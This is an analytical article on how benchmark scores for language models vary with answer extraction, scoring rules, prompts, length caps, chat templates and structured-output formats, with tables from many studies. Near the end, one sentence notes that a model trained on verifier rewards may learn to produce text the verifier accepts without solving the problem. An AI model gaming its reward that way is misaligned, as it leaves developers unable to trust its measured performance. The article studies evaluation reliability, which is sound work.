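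The gaps between scoring rules also depend on how the model runs. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Zhou, Sang, Xu and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with Qwen3's long reasoning switched off. They counted the responses that had the right answer in a box but got no credit because the extractor read only the "Answer:" line. For Qwen3-8B, this was 9.5% of responses across MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, far below the 59.6 points in Zhou's later test on MATH-500. The earlier prompt also had an extra sentence reminding the model to put its answer on a line of its own after "Answer:", which may have helped.

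The share was 18.1% for the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and 2.7% for the largest, which has 32 billion. Sang and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at following an unfamiliar format instruction. Giving credit for the missed boxes raised the smallest model's combined accuracy from 35.6% to 53.7%, and the largest model's from 48.4% to 51.1%.

Accepting only boxed answers is unsafe for some models. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) uses 64 saved responses to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an older and smaller model. It measures voting accuracy, where nine responses to a problem vote on the answer. When the extractor kept only the last boxed answer, voting accuracy fell from 54.92% to 37.36%. The vote counts all responses the extractor can't read as if they gave the same answer, so responses without boxes can outvote a correct answer. The same rule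 change shifted the voting accuracy of a further-trained version of the model by less than half a point.

### How much comes from symbolic equivalence

Switching from the second scorer to Math-Verify, the last step in the table, adds 18.2 points on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B and 22.8 for Qwen3-14B. Zhou attributes this gain to symbolic equivalence, and the post's examples are persuasive. The second scorer rejects 0.5 when the key is 1/2, and ½(*p* − *q*) when the key is (*p* − *q*)/2, while Math-Verify accepts both.

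But Math-Verify also brings its own extractor and normalization, so the last step changes three things at once.

Every AIME answer is a whole number, so there are no fractions or roots to rewrite, and checking symbolic equivalence should make almost no difference. The last step still adds 1.3 to 3.3 points in the AIME rows, where it marks 21 more responses correct out of 960 in total. Most of these gains presumably come from finding or cleaning up the answer differently.

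The published code suggests one way this could happen. In NVIDIA's adaptation of the DAPO scorer, the pattern keeps whatever follows "Answer:" on the same line. If a model writes `**Answer:**` as a bold heading and puts the box underneath, the pattern captures only the two closing asterisks. A scorer that looks for a box only when it finds no "Answer:" line would then miss the box and mark the response wrong, while Math-Verify would read the box. Zhou used an internal extension of the DAPO scorer, which may handle bold headings better.

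On MATH-500, the larger model got more credit from its "Answer:" lines than the smaller one and also gained more in the last step. Unreadable "Answer:" lines would produce this pattern, but two models are too few to tell whether they caused it.

Normalization may also account for some of the points. The LaTeX commands `\frac` and `\dfrac` produce the same fraction, but `\dfrac` prints it larger. Zhou lists `\dfrac{1}{2}` and `\frac{1}{2}` among the pairs that string comparison gets wrong, but also describes the first scorer as having a rule for `\dfrac`. NVIDIA's version has no such rule. If Zhou's lacked one too, a single text substitution would have marked those responses correct without any algebra.

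Symbolic equivalence could still be the main cause. MATH-500 has many fractions, roots and polynomials, and an extraction effect as small as the one on AIME would explain only a few of the 18 points. Checking this would require passing the second scorer's extracted strings to Math-Verify's comparison function, so that only the comparison changed, but Zhou doesn't report that test.

Some of the recovered points may also be undeserved. In one of Zhou's examples, the key is (*x* − 1)² and the model's answer is *x*² − 2*x* + 1. If the problem asked for a factored expression, Math-Verify marked a wrong answer correct. Math-Verify seems to have missed few correct answers, because when Zhou added a second pass that reads the "Answer:" line separately, these models' scores rose by at most 0.73 points.

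### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest re-scoring took place in February 2025, when Hugging Face replaced the mathematics scorer on its Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. The test has 1,324 problems. The old scorer had extracted only answers given in the one sentence it required.

Hugging Face doesn't say whether it graded saved responses or had the models answer again, so the old and new rules may not have been applied to the same outputs. But it describes the change as three lines of code, which suggests that the prompt stayed the same.

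On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models nearly tripled. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, which the old extractor didn't recognize. The examples in the prompt evidently weren't enough to make these models use a different format.

The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), and a few models gained nearly 90 points on these subjects. Hugging Face attributes the larger gains to algebra answers often being sets of solutions or matrices, which Math-Verify handles better. That may explain the higher averages, but a model that gained nearly 90 points must previously have had almost all of its correct answers rejected, including plain numbers, so the extractor was probably failing on nearly every response.

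The rankings changed too. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, just above models derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking, which also includes other tests, the top four kept their places, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

Hugging Face noticed the problem because Qwen models were scoring far below the figures their developers had published. Errors that inflate scores would be harder to discover this way, since few developers complain about them.

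The manual for Math-Verify compares it with two other scorers on MATH. A widely used evaluation harness gives 8.02%, Qwen's scorer gives 12.88%, and Math-Verify gives 13.28%. Hugging Face presents this as evidence that Math-Verify is the most accurate of the three, but a higher score alone doesn't show that, because a scorer that accepted every response would give 100%. The examples of correct answers that the old leaderboard scorer rejected are much better evidence. Qwen's scorer already provides most of the gain over the harness, and Math-Verify adds only 0.4 points.

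### Failure rates across 36 models

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how failures vary between models. They tested 36 open models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks. They prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. An extractor took the text after that phrase, and for mathematics, Math-Verify compared it with the answer key.

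As a reference, they had a large language model judge whether each response was correct. It agreed with human readers on 98.6% of the MATH responses the readers checked. They could then separate the accuracy each model lost because the extractor found no answer from the accuracy it lost because the extractor found an answer but the comparison went wrong. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | No answer found, GSM8K | No answer found, MATH | MATH points lost, no answer found | MATH points lost in comparison |
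|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 28.1% | 84.9% | 25.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.2% | 18.5% | 2.4 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25.4% | 92.1% | 71.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 18.9% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2% | 5.2% | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 2.0% | 34.5% | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.1% | 7.9% | 2.7 | 25.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 1.5 | 26.8 |

Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama-3 70B is an exception. The extractor found no answer in 92.1% of its MATH responses, the highest rate of all 36 models. Most of those responses were correct, and the extraction failures lowered the model's score by 71.5 points. Llama-3 1B had a similar failure rate of 84.9% but lost only 25.5 points, because most of the affected responses were wrong anyway.

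Some responses had no final answer because they were cut off at 2,048 tokens, a short limit for competition problems. Qwen-3 14B gave no readable answer to half of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 6.1% on MATH. These cut-off responses also distort the paper's summary chart, which gives five mathematics benchmarks equal weight even though two of them are AIME sets with 30 problems each. The chart puts Qwen-3 32B's failure rate at around 20%, but the rate was 0.6% on GSM8K and 6.3% on MATH.

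On MATH, most of the stronger models lost about 25 points on responses where the extractor had found an answer, even though Math-Verify compared the answers. They lost fewer points to missing answers. The 25-point loss is hard to reconcile with Zhou's results, where Math-Verify gave two Qwen3 models around 95% on MATH-500. The reference judge's errors are far too rare to explain the loss.

The difference may lie in how the two projects used the library. By default, Math-Verify parses LaTeX only inside a mathematical environment, such as a pair of dollar signs or a box. Once a program has removed the box from one of MATH's keys, what remains is bare LaTeX, such as `\frac{1}{2}`. If Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues passed the keys to the library in this form, it would have misparsed many of them. This is a guess, but it fits the results on GSM8K, where the keys are plain integers and the comparison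 lowered the scores of most of the stronger models by about a point or less. Whatever the cause, two papers can both report using Math-Verify and still apply scorers whose results differ by tens of points.

A large loss in accuracy doesn't always lower a model's rank. Qwen-3 32B lost 28.3 points on MATH but rose four places among the 36 models, because many of the other models lost about as much. Llama-3 70B fell 16 places on MATH and 18 on GSM8K. A bad scorer can preserve rankings if it penalizes every model about equally, but this one clearly penalized some models more than others.

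### Letters with text after them

The comparison rule can cause even larger scoring errors on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' extractor found an answer in every response from a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM model, but the model's score was still 79.2 points too low. The extractor kept the rest of the line after "Final answer:", and the comparison rule required an exact match with the option's letter, so a response ending "Final answer: B) the Sun" would be marked wrong even when B was correct.

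*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, found a gap of almost the same size. The same responses from a model called Primus-Merged score 0.3% when they have to match the answer letter exactly and 80.0% when they only have to begin with it. The benchmark's own evaluation program reports both figures and a third, with no indication of which is official.

Accepting any response that begins with the right letter avoids this missed credit, but it can give false credit. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines an extractor from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that trains reasoning models. The extractor returns the whole response when it finds no box. If the comparison rule checks only the first character, a response that opens with the word "Answer" counts as option A. Among 33,000 multiple-choice outputs, 6.99% of those from base models and 4.61% of those from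 trained models earned credit through the first character of the whole response.

The same study compared this extractor with the one for MATH. Their verdicts matched on every item under exact matching, but on only 94.31% under first-character matching. The whole difference came from how the first-character rule treated responses without a box, but someone who had tested only with that rule might have concluded that one extractor was better at finding boxes.

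## Changing the prompt, the separators and the length limit

Changing the prompt or the generation cap changes what the model writes, so a difference in accuracy no longer has to come from the scorer. The model might reason better, finish more of its responses before the cap, or put more of its answers in a form the extractor can read. Splitting the extraction rate into two parts gives, roughly,

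accuracy = share of responses finished × share of those the extractor can read × share of those that are correct

Suppose a model finishes 80% of its responses, the extractor gets an answer from 95% of those, and 90% of the extracted answers are correct. Accuracy is 68.4%. If a new prompt shortens the responses so that the model finishes all of them, accuracy rises to 85.5% with no improvement in reasoning.

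### Blank lines between worked examples

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed CoT-SEP, which aims to improve chain-of-thought prompting by adding a separator after each of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written. Drawing on psychology, they reasoned that people remember information better in chunks, so a dense block of examples might overload a model too. They ran each version three times on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

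| Separator after each example | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.4% | 46.5% |
| One newline | 71.0% | 46.0% |
| Two newlines | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Three newlines | 71.7% | 49.3% |
| `###` | 70.6% | 47.1% |
| `***` | 70.9% | 46.3% |
| HTML line-break tag, one form | 71.6% | 46.6% |
| HTML line-break tag, another form | 70.0% | 45.8% |
| A mixture | 71.3% | 47.6% |

Park and colleagues conclude that separators significantly improve reasoning. Their best result is a gain of 2.8 points on AQuA-RAT with three newlines as the separator, which is seven questions out of 254. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.1 points here. On GSM8K, the gain is 1.3 points and the standard error is also about 1.3.

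The paper reports much smaller uncertainties, such as ±0.19 for the 49.3% score, but these measure only how much it varied when the same model answered the same questions three times. They leave out the larger uncertainty about whether the gain would hold on other questions.

Both prompts were tested on the same questions, so the comparison is more precise than the standard error of a single score suggests. But a 2.8-point gain would reach two standard errors only if switching prompts changed whether the answer was marked correct on about 5% of the questions or fewer. So few changes would be surprising for a model that gets half the questions wrong.

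Three newlines was also chosen as the best of eight layouts based on results on the test questions themselves. The two line-break tags differ by 1.6 points on GSM8K, which is more than the gain from three newlines, even though there is little reason to expect one tag to help reasoning more than the other.

The placement of newlines may matter more. When Park and colleagues put the newlines between sentences inside each example, AQuA-RAT accuracy fell to between 44.2% and 45.8%. They point out that this layout visually groups each answer with the next question.

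Other features of a prompt can change scores much more. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. It's unclear how much of that range came from unreadable answers.

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and adjusted the extractor for each model and dataset until few answers were unreadable. They found only slight differences between several prompts that ask for reasoning, while reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 66.9 points over answering directly. They didn't test separators, but their results suggest that some of the prompt sensitivity in other studies comes from extraction.

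### A cap of 128 tokens

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models. Three newlines lowered GSM8K accuracy slightly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-4. GPT-4-turbo gained the most, going from 63.0% to 68.1% on GSM8K and from 31.4% to 34.0% on AQuA-RAT.

GPT-4-turbo's 31.4% is very odd, since GPT-4, an older model from the same company, scored 71.1% with the same prompt. The likely cause is the generation cap, which was only 128 tokens in this comparison. The worked examples are a few sentences long, so a model that copied their style could fit an answer within the cap, while a wordier model would often run out of tokens first.

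This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how many responses hit the cap. The third dataset, CommonsenseQA, supports it. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo both scored 86.4% there, where a sentence or two of reasoning is usually enough. Their scores differ only on the mathematics problems, which need longer solutions.

One of the paper's examples also looks like a truncated response. The problem asks for the average of three guesses. Without separators, the model correctly works out guesses of 80, 60 and 100, then stops at "(80 + 60 + 100) / 3 = 240", before the last division. By a rough count, that response is 125 tokens long. With separators, the model words some steps more briefly and reaches 80. Park and colleagues present this as separators fixing the reasoning, but a cap on response length would produce the same two responses. They state the 128-token cap only for the comparison across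 models, so it may not apply to this example.

If separators made GPT-4-turbo imitate the short examples more closely, they would have raised its score by helping it finish its solutions within the length limit. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether this happened.

Verma measured the effect of the length limit by running Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K test problems with seven different limits, keeping the prompts and the extractor the same.

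| Generation cap | Accuracy | Responses that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 8 tokens, the model got one of 1,319 problems right. That score is too low for anyone to publish as a measure of ability, but the 51.55% at 256 tokens looks like an ordinary score for a mediocre model.

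A response that hits the cap can still be marked correct. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, so at least 10.7 of the 51.55 points came from responses that were cut off. Presumably the model had already written its answer in these and was still generating text. The formula at the start is therefore only approximate.

In a closer comparison on 512 of the problems, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 changed 197 verdicts from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 on the full test set changed only seven answers, none of which became correct. The average response grew from 290 tokens to 293, so a generous cap adds few tokens when most responses stop on their own.

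A length limit that suits one setting can be far too short for another. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, and found that the reasoning used all 256 on average, leaving none for the answer. Accuracy was still 8.4%, so the scorer must have been extracting numbers from unfinished reasoning.

### Stopping at a colon

A response can also end early because of a stop string, a piece of text that ends generation as soon as the model writes it. When the prompt contains worked examples, the model may answer the question and then continue the pattern by inventing another, which a stop string such as "Question:" prevents.

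The early Open LLM Leaderboard also stopped generation at a plain colon on GSM8K. The forum post *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* describes a model that had to average three typing speeds. The model wrote that it would add them and divide by 3, followed by a colon, and generation stopped there, before the calculation. Without the stop string, the same model continued to `#### 52`, which was correct.

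Hugging Face replied that it had copied the setting from EleutherAI's evaluation harness, the program that ran the tests, so that anyone could reproduce the results. The harness had since dropped the setting, but Hugging Face lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models at once.

Using a colon as a stop string penalizes models that put one before their calculations, but not a model that writes "so the average is" without a colon. The damage is also easy to miss. A response that ends at a stop string never reaches the length limit, so the share of responses that hit the limit can be zero even when many solutions break off halfway.

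In another complaint about the leaderboard, *Inquiry Regarding Accuracy Calculation for GSM8K Metric*, qwerwxy noted that Aquila2-34B had scored 0.61% on GSM8K, or 8 problems. Rescoring the saved responses gave 56.25%, or 742 problems. The stop string hadn't removed those answers, since they were in the saved text. Hugging Face explained that the scorer required a very specific answer format. The post doesn't give the rescoring rule, which may have been too lenient, but only an extremely lenient rule could account for most of the difference.

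### Chat templates

Chat models receive their input in a template that marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Each model family has its own markers, which its chat models learn in training. A base model trained mostly on raw text may not process them correctly.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared prompts on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of math models that many RLVR studies start from. Before any reinforcement learning, the models did better on the bare question than on the same question inside Qwen's chat template. Liu and colleagues suggested that the developers had trained the models on questions and answers joined as plain text, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt.

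An unsuitable template could lower accuracy in all three ways. The model might solve the problem less well, keep writing until it reaches the length limit, or leave out the box. The starting score therefore depends on the template. If researchers test the base model only with an unsuitable one, part of the gain they later report may come from recovering an ability the model already had.

Verma gives an example from MMLU in which almost all of the effect came from how the scorer read the answer. Qwen3-14B, a chat-trained model, scored 77.2% when it generated an answer inside its chat template. It scored 75.8% with no template when the scorer compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. But when the scorer compared these probabilities at the first position of a reply inside the template, the score was 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

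The scoring method relied on the reply starting with the letter, but evidently it often didn't. The gap between this method and reading a generated answer was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

### Do required formats harm reasoning?

Even asking for a closing phrase can affect more than the last line of a response. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) separates these effects unusually well. It studies diffusion language models, which can fill in parts of a response in any order instead of always writing from left to right. The paper compares three instructions on 247 GSM8K questions. All three ask for the phrase "The answer is", and in checks on a nearly identical set of questions, the extractor found an answer in every response.

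When the instruction allowed only the answer, accuracy was 45.7%. When it asked for the closing phrase and didn't mention reasoning, the model nearly always reasoned, and accuracy was 77.7%. Since the extractor could read all the answers, the 32-point gain must come from the written reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" then lowered accuracy to 72.9%. When the model had to fill in blocks of 32 tokens in order, however, the same words raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4%.

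A stricter option is JSON, which stores data in named fields, as in `{"reason": "...", "answer": "18"}`. This makes extraction easy because the program can read the "answer" field directly. Developers can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that such formats damage reasoning. The table shows their GSM8K results for plain text, requests for JSON of any kind, and requests for JSON with particular fields. To avoid extraction errors, they had a language model find the answers.

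| Model | Plain text | Any JSON | JSON with set fields | JSON parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues say parsing errors aren't the main cause of the losses. That's true for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which lost about 25 points with almost no parsing errors, but it looks wrong for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku's parsing errors probably come from the runs with set fields, and if so, they could account for nearly all of its 64-point loss.

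They also found a less obvious problem in a task called Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names. When GPT-3.5-Turbo used OpenAI's JSON mode, every response put the answer field before the reason field, so the model had to answer before doing any working. This is a real loss of reasoning, but reordering the fields might fix it without giving up JSON.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. It showed that the prompts weren't comparable. One prompt for the JSON condition told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored 78% on GSM8K with an enforced format and 77% without one. On Last Letter, it scored 77% with an enforced format and 73% without one.

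Kurt also rescored some saved plain-text responses to Last Letter. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to read the answers, and 61% with a set of looser patterns. The original comparison had therefore scored plain text very leniently. But Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at the responses they would score, so the 61% may overstate the responses' accuracy.

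The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the claim that enforced formats improve performance is much less so, because Last Letter has only 150 test questions and a four-point difference amounts to just six. An independent test, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), reports that structured output hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance on some tasks, but the result for Gemini 1.5 Flash was less clear.

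### The request or the enforcement?

Later studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models the same prompts with and without constrained decoding, which enforces the format. Across three reasoning tests and four formats, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6 points.

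Their results on MATH-500 show how extraction can exaggerate such losses. The average loss from required formats was 10.1 points with a rule-based scorer and 6.6 points when a language model judged the answers. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from answers the rule-based scorer couldn't handle. This problem was most common with Markdown, where the rules rejected 10.5% of responses that the judge accepted, compared with 3.3% for free text.

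The remaining loss probably reflects worse solutions. Constrained decoding raised the share of responses in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy, which didn't depend on valid formatting, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free-text ones, and that answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. Models may be leaving out useful steps in order to fill in the fields.

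Verma came to the opposite conclusion and attributes the loss in accuracy to enforcing the format. On 200 GSM8K problems, the effect of asking for JSON on three models ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. An average doesn't show the large differences between models. In Lee and colleagues' MATH-500 results, enforcing JSON increased the loss from 9.1 to 15.6 points for Qwen3-8B and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B. Verma's chapter doesn't report truncation rates or whether the JSON had a field for reasoning before the answer, so the cause of Llama's 25-point loss is unknown.

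Truncation had already invalidated one of Verma's measurements. In the first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text because its long reasoning mode was on and its responses hit the length limit. With that mode off, it scored 90.9%. Verma noticed the problem only because the first score was too low to be plausible for this model. A smaller error of the same kind might have been mistaken for an effect of the format.

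Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose a model has finished its working on the problem about Janet's ducks. It gives 18 a probability of 0.6 as the next token, a dollar sign 0.3 and 9 the remaining 0.1. If the format allows only digits, constrained decoding removes the dollar sign and rescales the rest, so 18 now has a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. For an answer of *T* tokens,

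P(correct answer with constraint) = P(correct answer without it) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ), with *t* = *T*

where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step along the correct answer. No *Z* can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall, provided that the format permits it.

The proof assumes fixed working, though, and treats a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. In the example, a model that chose the dollar sign might then have written $18, which a good extractor would accept. The guarantee is mainly about readable answers. It doesn't apply when the model has to reason inside JSON from the start, because the constraint can then change the working.

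With matching prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding did at least as well as free decoding. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters on Last Letter. However, such constraints give the decoder information about the answer that an unconstrained model has to work out or get from the prompt.

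*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) comes closest to measuring the three effects separately. Fan gave models 100 of the hardest MATH problems with a short prompt, a long JSON prompt, and a long prose prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON prompt. None of the responses had parsing errors.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
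| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

For Haiku, the extra content accounts for 8 points of the loss and JSON for another 28. Fan attributes Haiku's overall loss largely to truncation, which leaves answers unfinished. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan quadrupled the token limit and no response hit it, so worse reasoning is the likely explanation there. On GSM8K, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points, which may be why Verma found so little harm from merely asking for it.

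Fan argues that accuracy falls because formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. The difference between Sonnet and Haiku fits this only loosely, since they scored almost the same with the short prompt. But separating the two tasks does help. When the models reasoned in free text and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini 87%. Lee and colleagues also used a separate second call to the model, which significantly improved accuracy in 19 of 24 comparisons on MATH-500.

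## Checking extractors against human and model readers

When two scorers disagree about a response, someone has to read the response to find out which is right. Several groups have had people read hundreds or thousands of responses and either record each committed answer or judge whether it matches the answer key. The groups then count how often a scorer reaches the same result. Because reading is slow, some groups have a strong language model label most of the responses and have people check a sample.

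### Right verdicts from wrong extractions

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, trained small language models solely to extract answers. They tested the models on 4,482 responses to 11 tasks held out of the training data, and people labelled the answers in two rounds. The table shows the results for mathematics, where the percentages are consistent with a set of 640 responses. The first three rows are evaluation frameworks that extract answers with regular expressions.

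| Method | Extracted the right answer | Gave the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| EleutherAI's harness | 20.9% | 58.1% |
| OpenCompass | 68.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 93.1% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 92.3% | 99.7% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5% | 99.7% |

Verdicts are right more often than extractions because many extraction errors don't change the verdict. Suppose a model concludes that Janet makes $20 a day from her ducks, but the extractor picks out 9, the number of eggs. The correct answer is 18, so the response is rightly marked wrong with either number. The larger xFinder model made extraction errors on about 29 of the 640 responses but gave only two wrong verdicts.

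Extraction failures cause more grading errors when the model being tested is stronger. If an extractor fails on a fifth of all responses, whether or not they are right, and failures are scored as incorrect, it misgrades 10% of responses from a model that solves half the problems and 19% from one that solves 95%. Someone who checks an extractor on a weak model will therefore underestimate its grading errors on a strong one.

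Yu and colleagues don't separate false credit from missed credit, but their GSM8K example suggests that missed credit is more common. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 80.2% with xFinder, 80.3% with the harness's patterns, 77.0% with OpenCompass's and 2.2% with UltraEval's. The harness did well there but badly in the table, probably because the prompts differed. On another labelled set, where models were prompted to end with "The answer is", the harness extracted 75.0% of the mathematics answers correctly.

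xFinder has an advantage in this comparison, since the same team defined what counts as the final answer, labelled the test set and trained the model to follow the definition. GPT-4 had not been trained on that definition. It extracted only 67.0% of the answers correctly but gave the right verdict on 93.1% when asked to judge the responses directly, and on 96.1% when it reasoned first. Some of its extraction errors may be differences over what to return when a response is unclear.

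### Human agreement on multiple choice

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 responses from eight models to multiple-choice questions. The readers recorded a letter from A to D, or that the response had no valid answer. The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

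The table multiplies kappa by 100.

| Prompt | Patterns and readers | xFinder (8B) and readers | Readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

If the four letters are equally common, a kappa of 84.3 means that the patterns and the readers agree on about 88% of responses. Agreement is lowest when models write out their reasoning, which is now the usual way to test them. xFinder does better than the patterns but also loses accuracy on these responses. The readers lose hardly any, so the responses aren't inherently ambiguous.

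The choice of extractor affects whether step-by-step reasoning appears to improve accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a revised set of general-knowledge questions, the patterns gave an average accuracy of 57.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. With xFinder, the figures were 60.3% and 58.0%. A researcher who used only the patterns would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned responses and 0.6% of the fixed-format ones, so most of the difference between the extractors is probably due to correct answers that the patterns missed.

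Human readers also need rules, and the rules vary. If a response argues for option C but ends with "Answer: A", Molfese and colleagues class it as having no valid answer, even if A is correct, whereas a rule that takes the last stated answer would give credit. High agreement between readers shows that they applied the same rule consistently, but not that everyone would choose that rule.

### Strict and generous judges

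A model can also compare the answer with the key, and researchers often call such a model a verifier or a judge. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,989 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and one response to each from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Two people labelled every response and a third reviewed the labels. Agreement between annotators was 0.88 to 0.92.

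The study reports each verifier's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of correct responses it accepts. A verifier with a recall of 80% rejects a fifth of the correct responses. Together, the two figures show which kind of error a verifier makes, if we know how many responses were correct. The recall figures for mathematics are consistent with 362 correct responses out of about 1,000. The last three columns below are estimates based on that count, given as percentages of all the mathematics responses.

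| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Missed credit | False credit | Score it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | 81.6% | 55.8% | 16 | 2 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 76.2% | 81.2% | 7 | 17 | 46 |
| general-verify | 68.8% | 88.1% | 4 | 27 | 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 80.1% | 7 | 7 | 36 |

QwQ-32B scores about 36% by the human labels, but it would score 23% if graded by xVerify and 59% if graded by general-verify. Grading with Qwen3-14B would give the right total even though it misjudges about one response in seven, because the wrong answers it accepts offset the correct ones it rejects.

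Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict, while general-purpose models are more inclusive and accept more wrong answers. In mathematics, this holds for the xVerify models but not for the other two trained verifiers, which accept many wrong answers. Every model received the prompt written for xVerify, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

The published figures may not all be reliable. The recall values of the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between two of the paper's tables, which looks like a copying error. The xVerify model in the table above has the same recall in both. The recall of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in mathematics falls from 92.0% to 47.5% when it is allowed to write a longer verdict, although its accuracy barely changes.

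R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 study *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* on mathematical reasoning. Li and colleagues cite that study to show that both rule-based and model-based verifiers are unreliable. Rule-based verifiers reject correct answers written in unusual forms. When a model-based verifier supplies training rewards, the model being trained may learn to write text that the verifier accepts without solving the problem.

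### How accurate is a model judge?

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, whose failure rates for 36 models appear above, also compared several judges. Their reference labels came from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with eleven human readers on 97.5% of 3,212 judgments across all 15 benchmarks. The table shows how often each method matched those labels.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
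| Pattern, then Math-Verify | 94.4% | 73.3% | 87.7% |
| BERT-as-a-Judge (0.2 billion parameters) | 98.8% | 93.7% | 89.8% |
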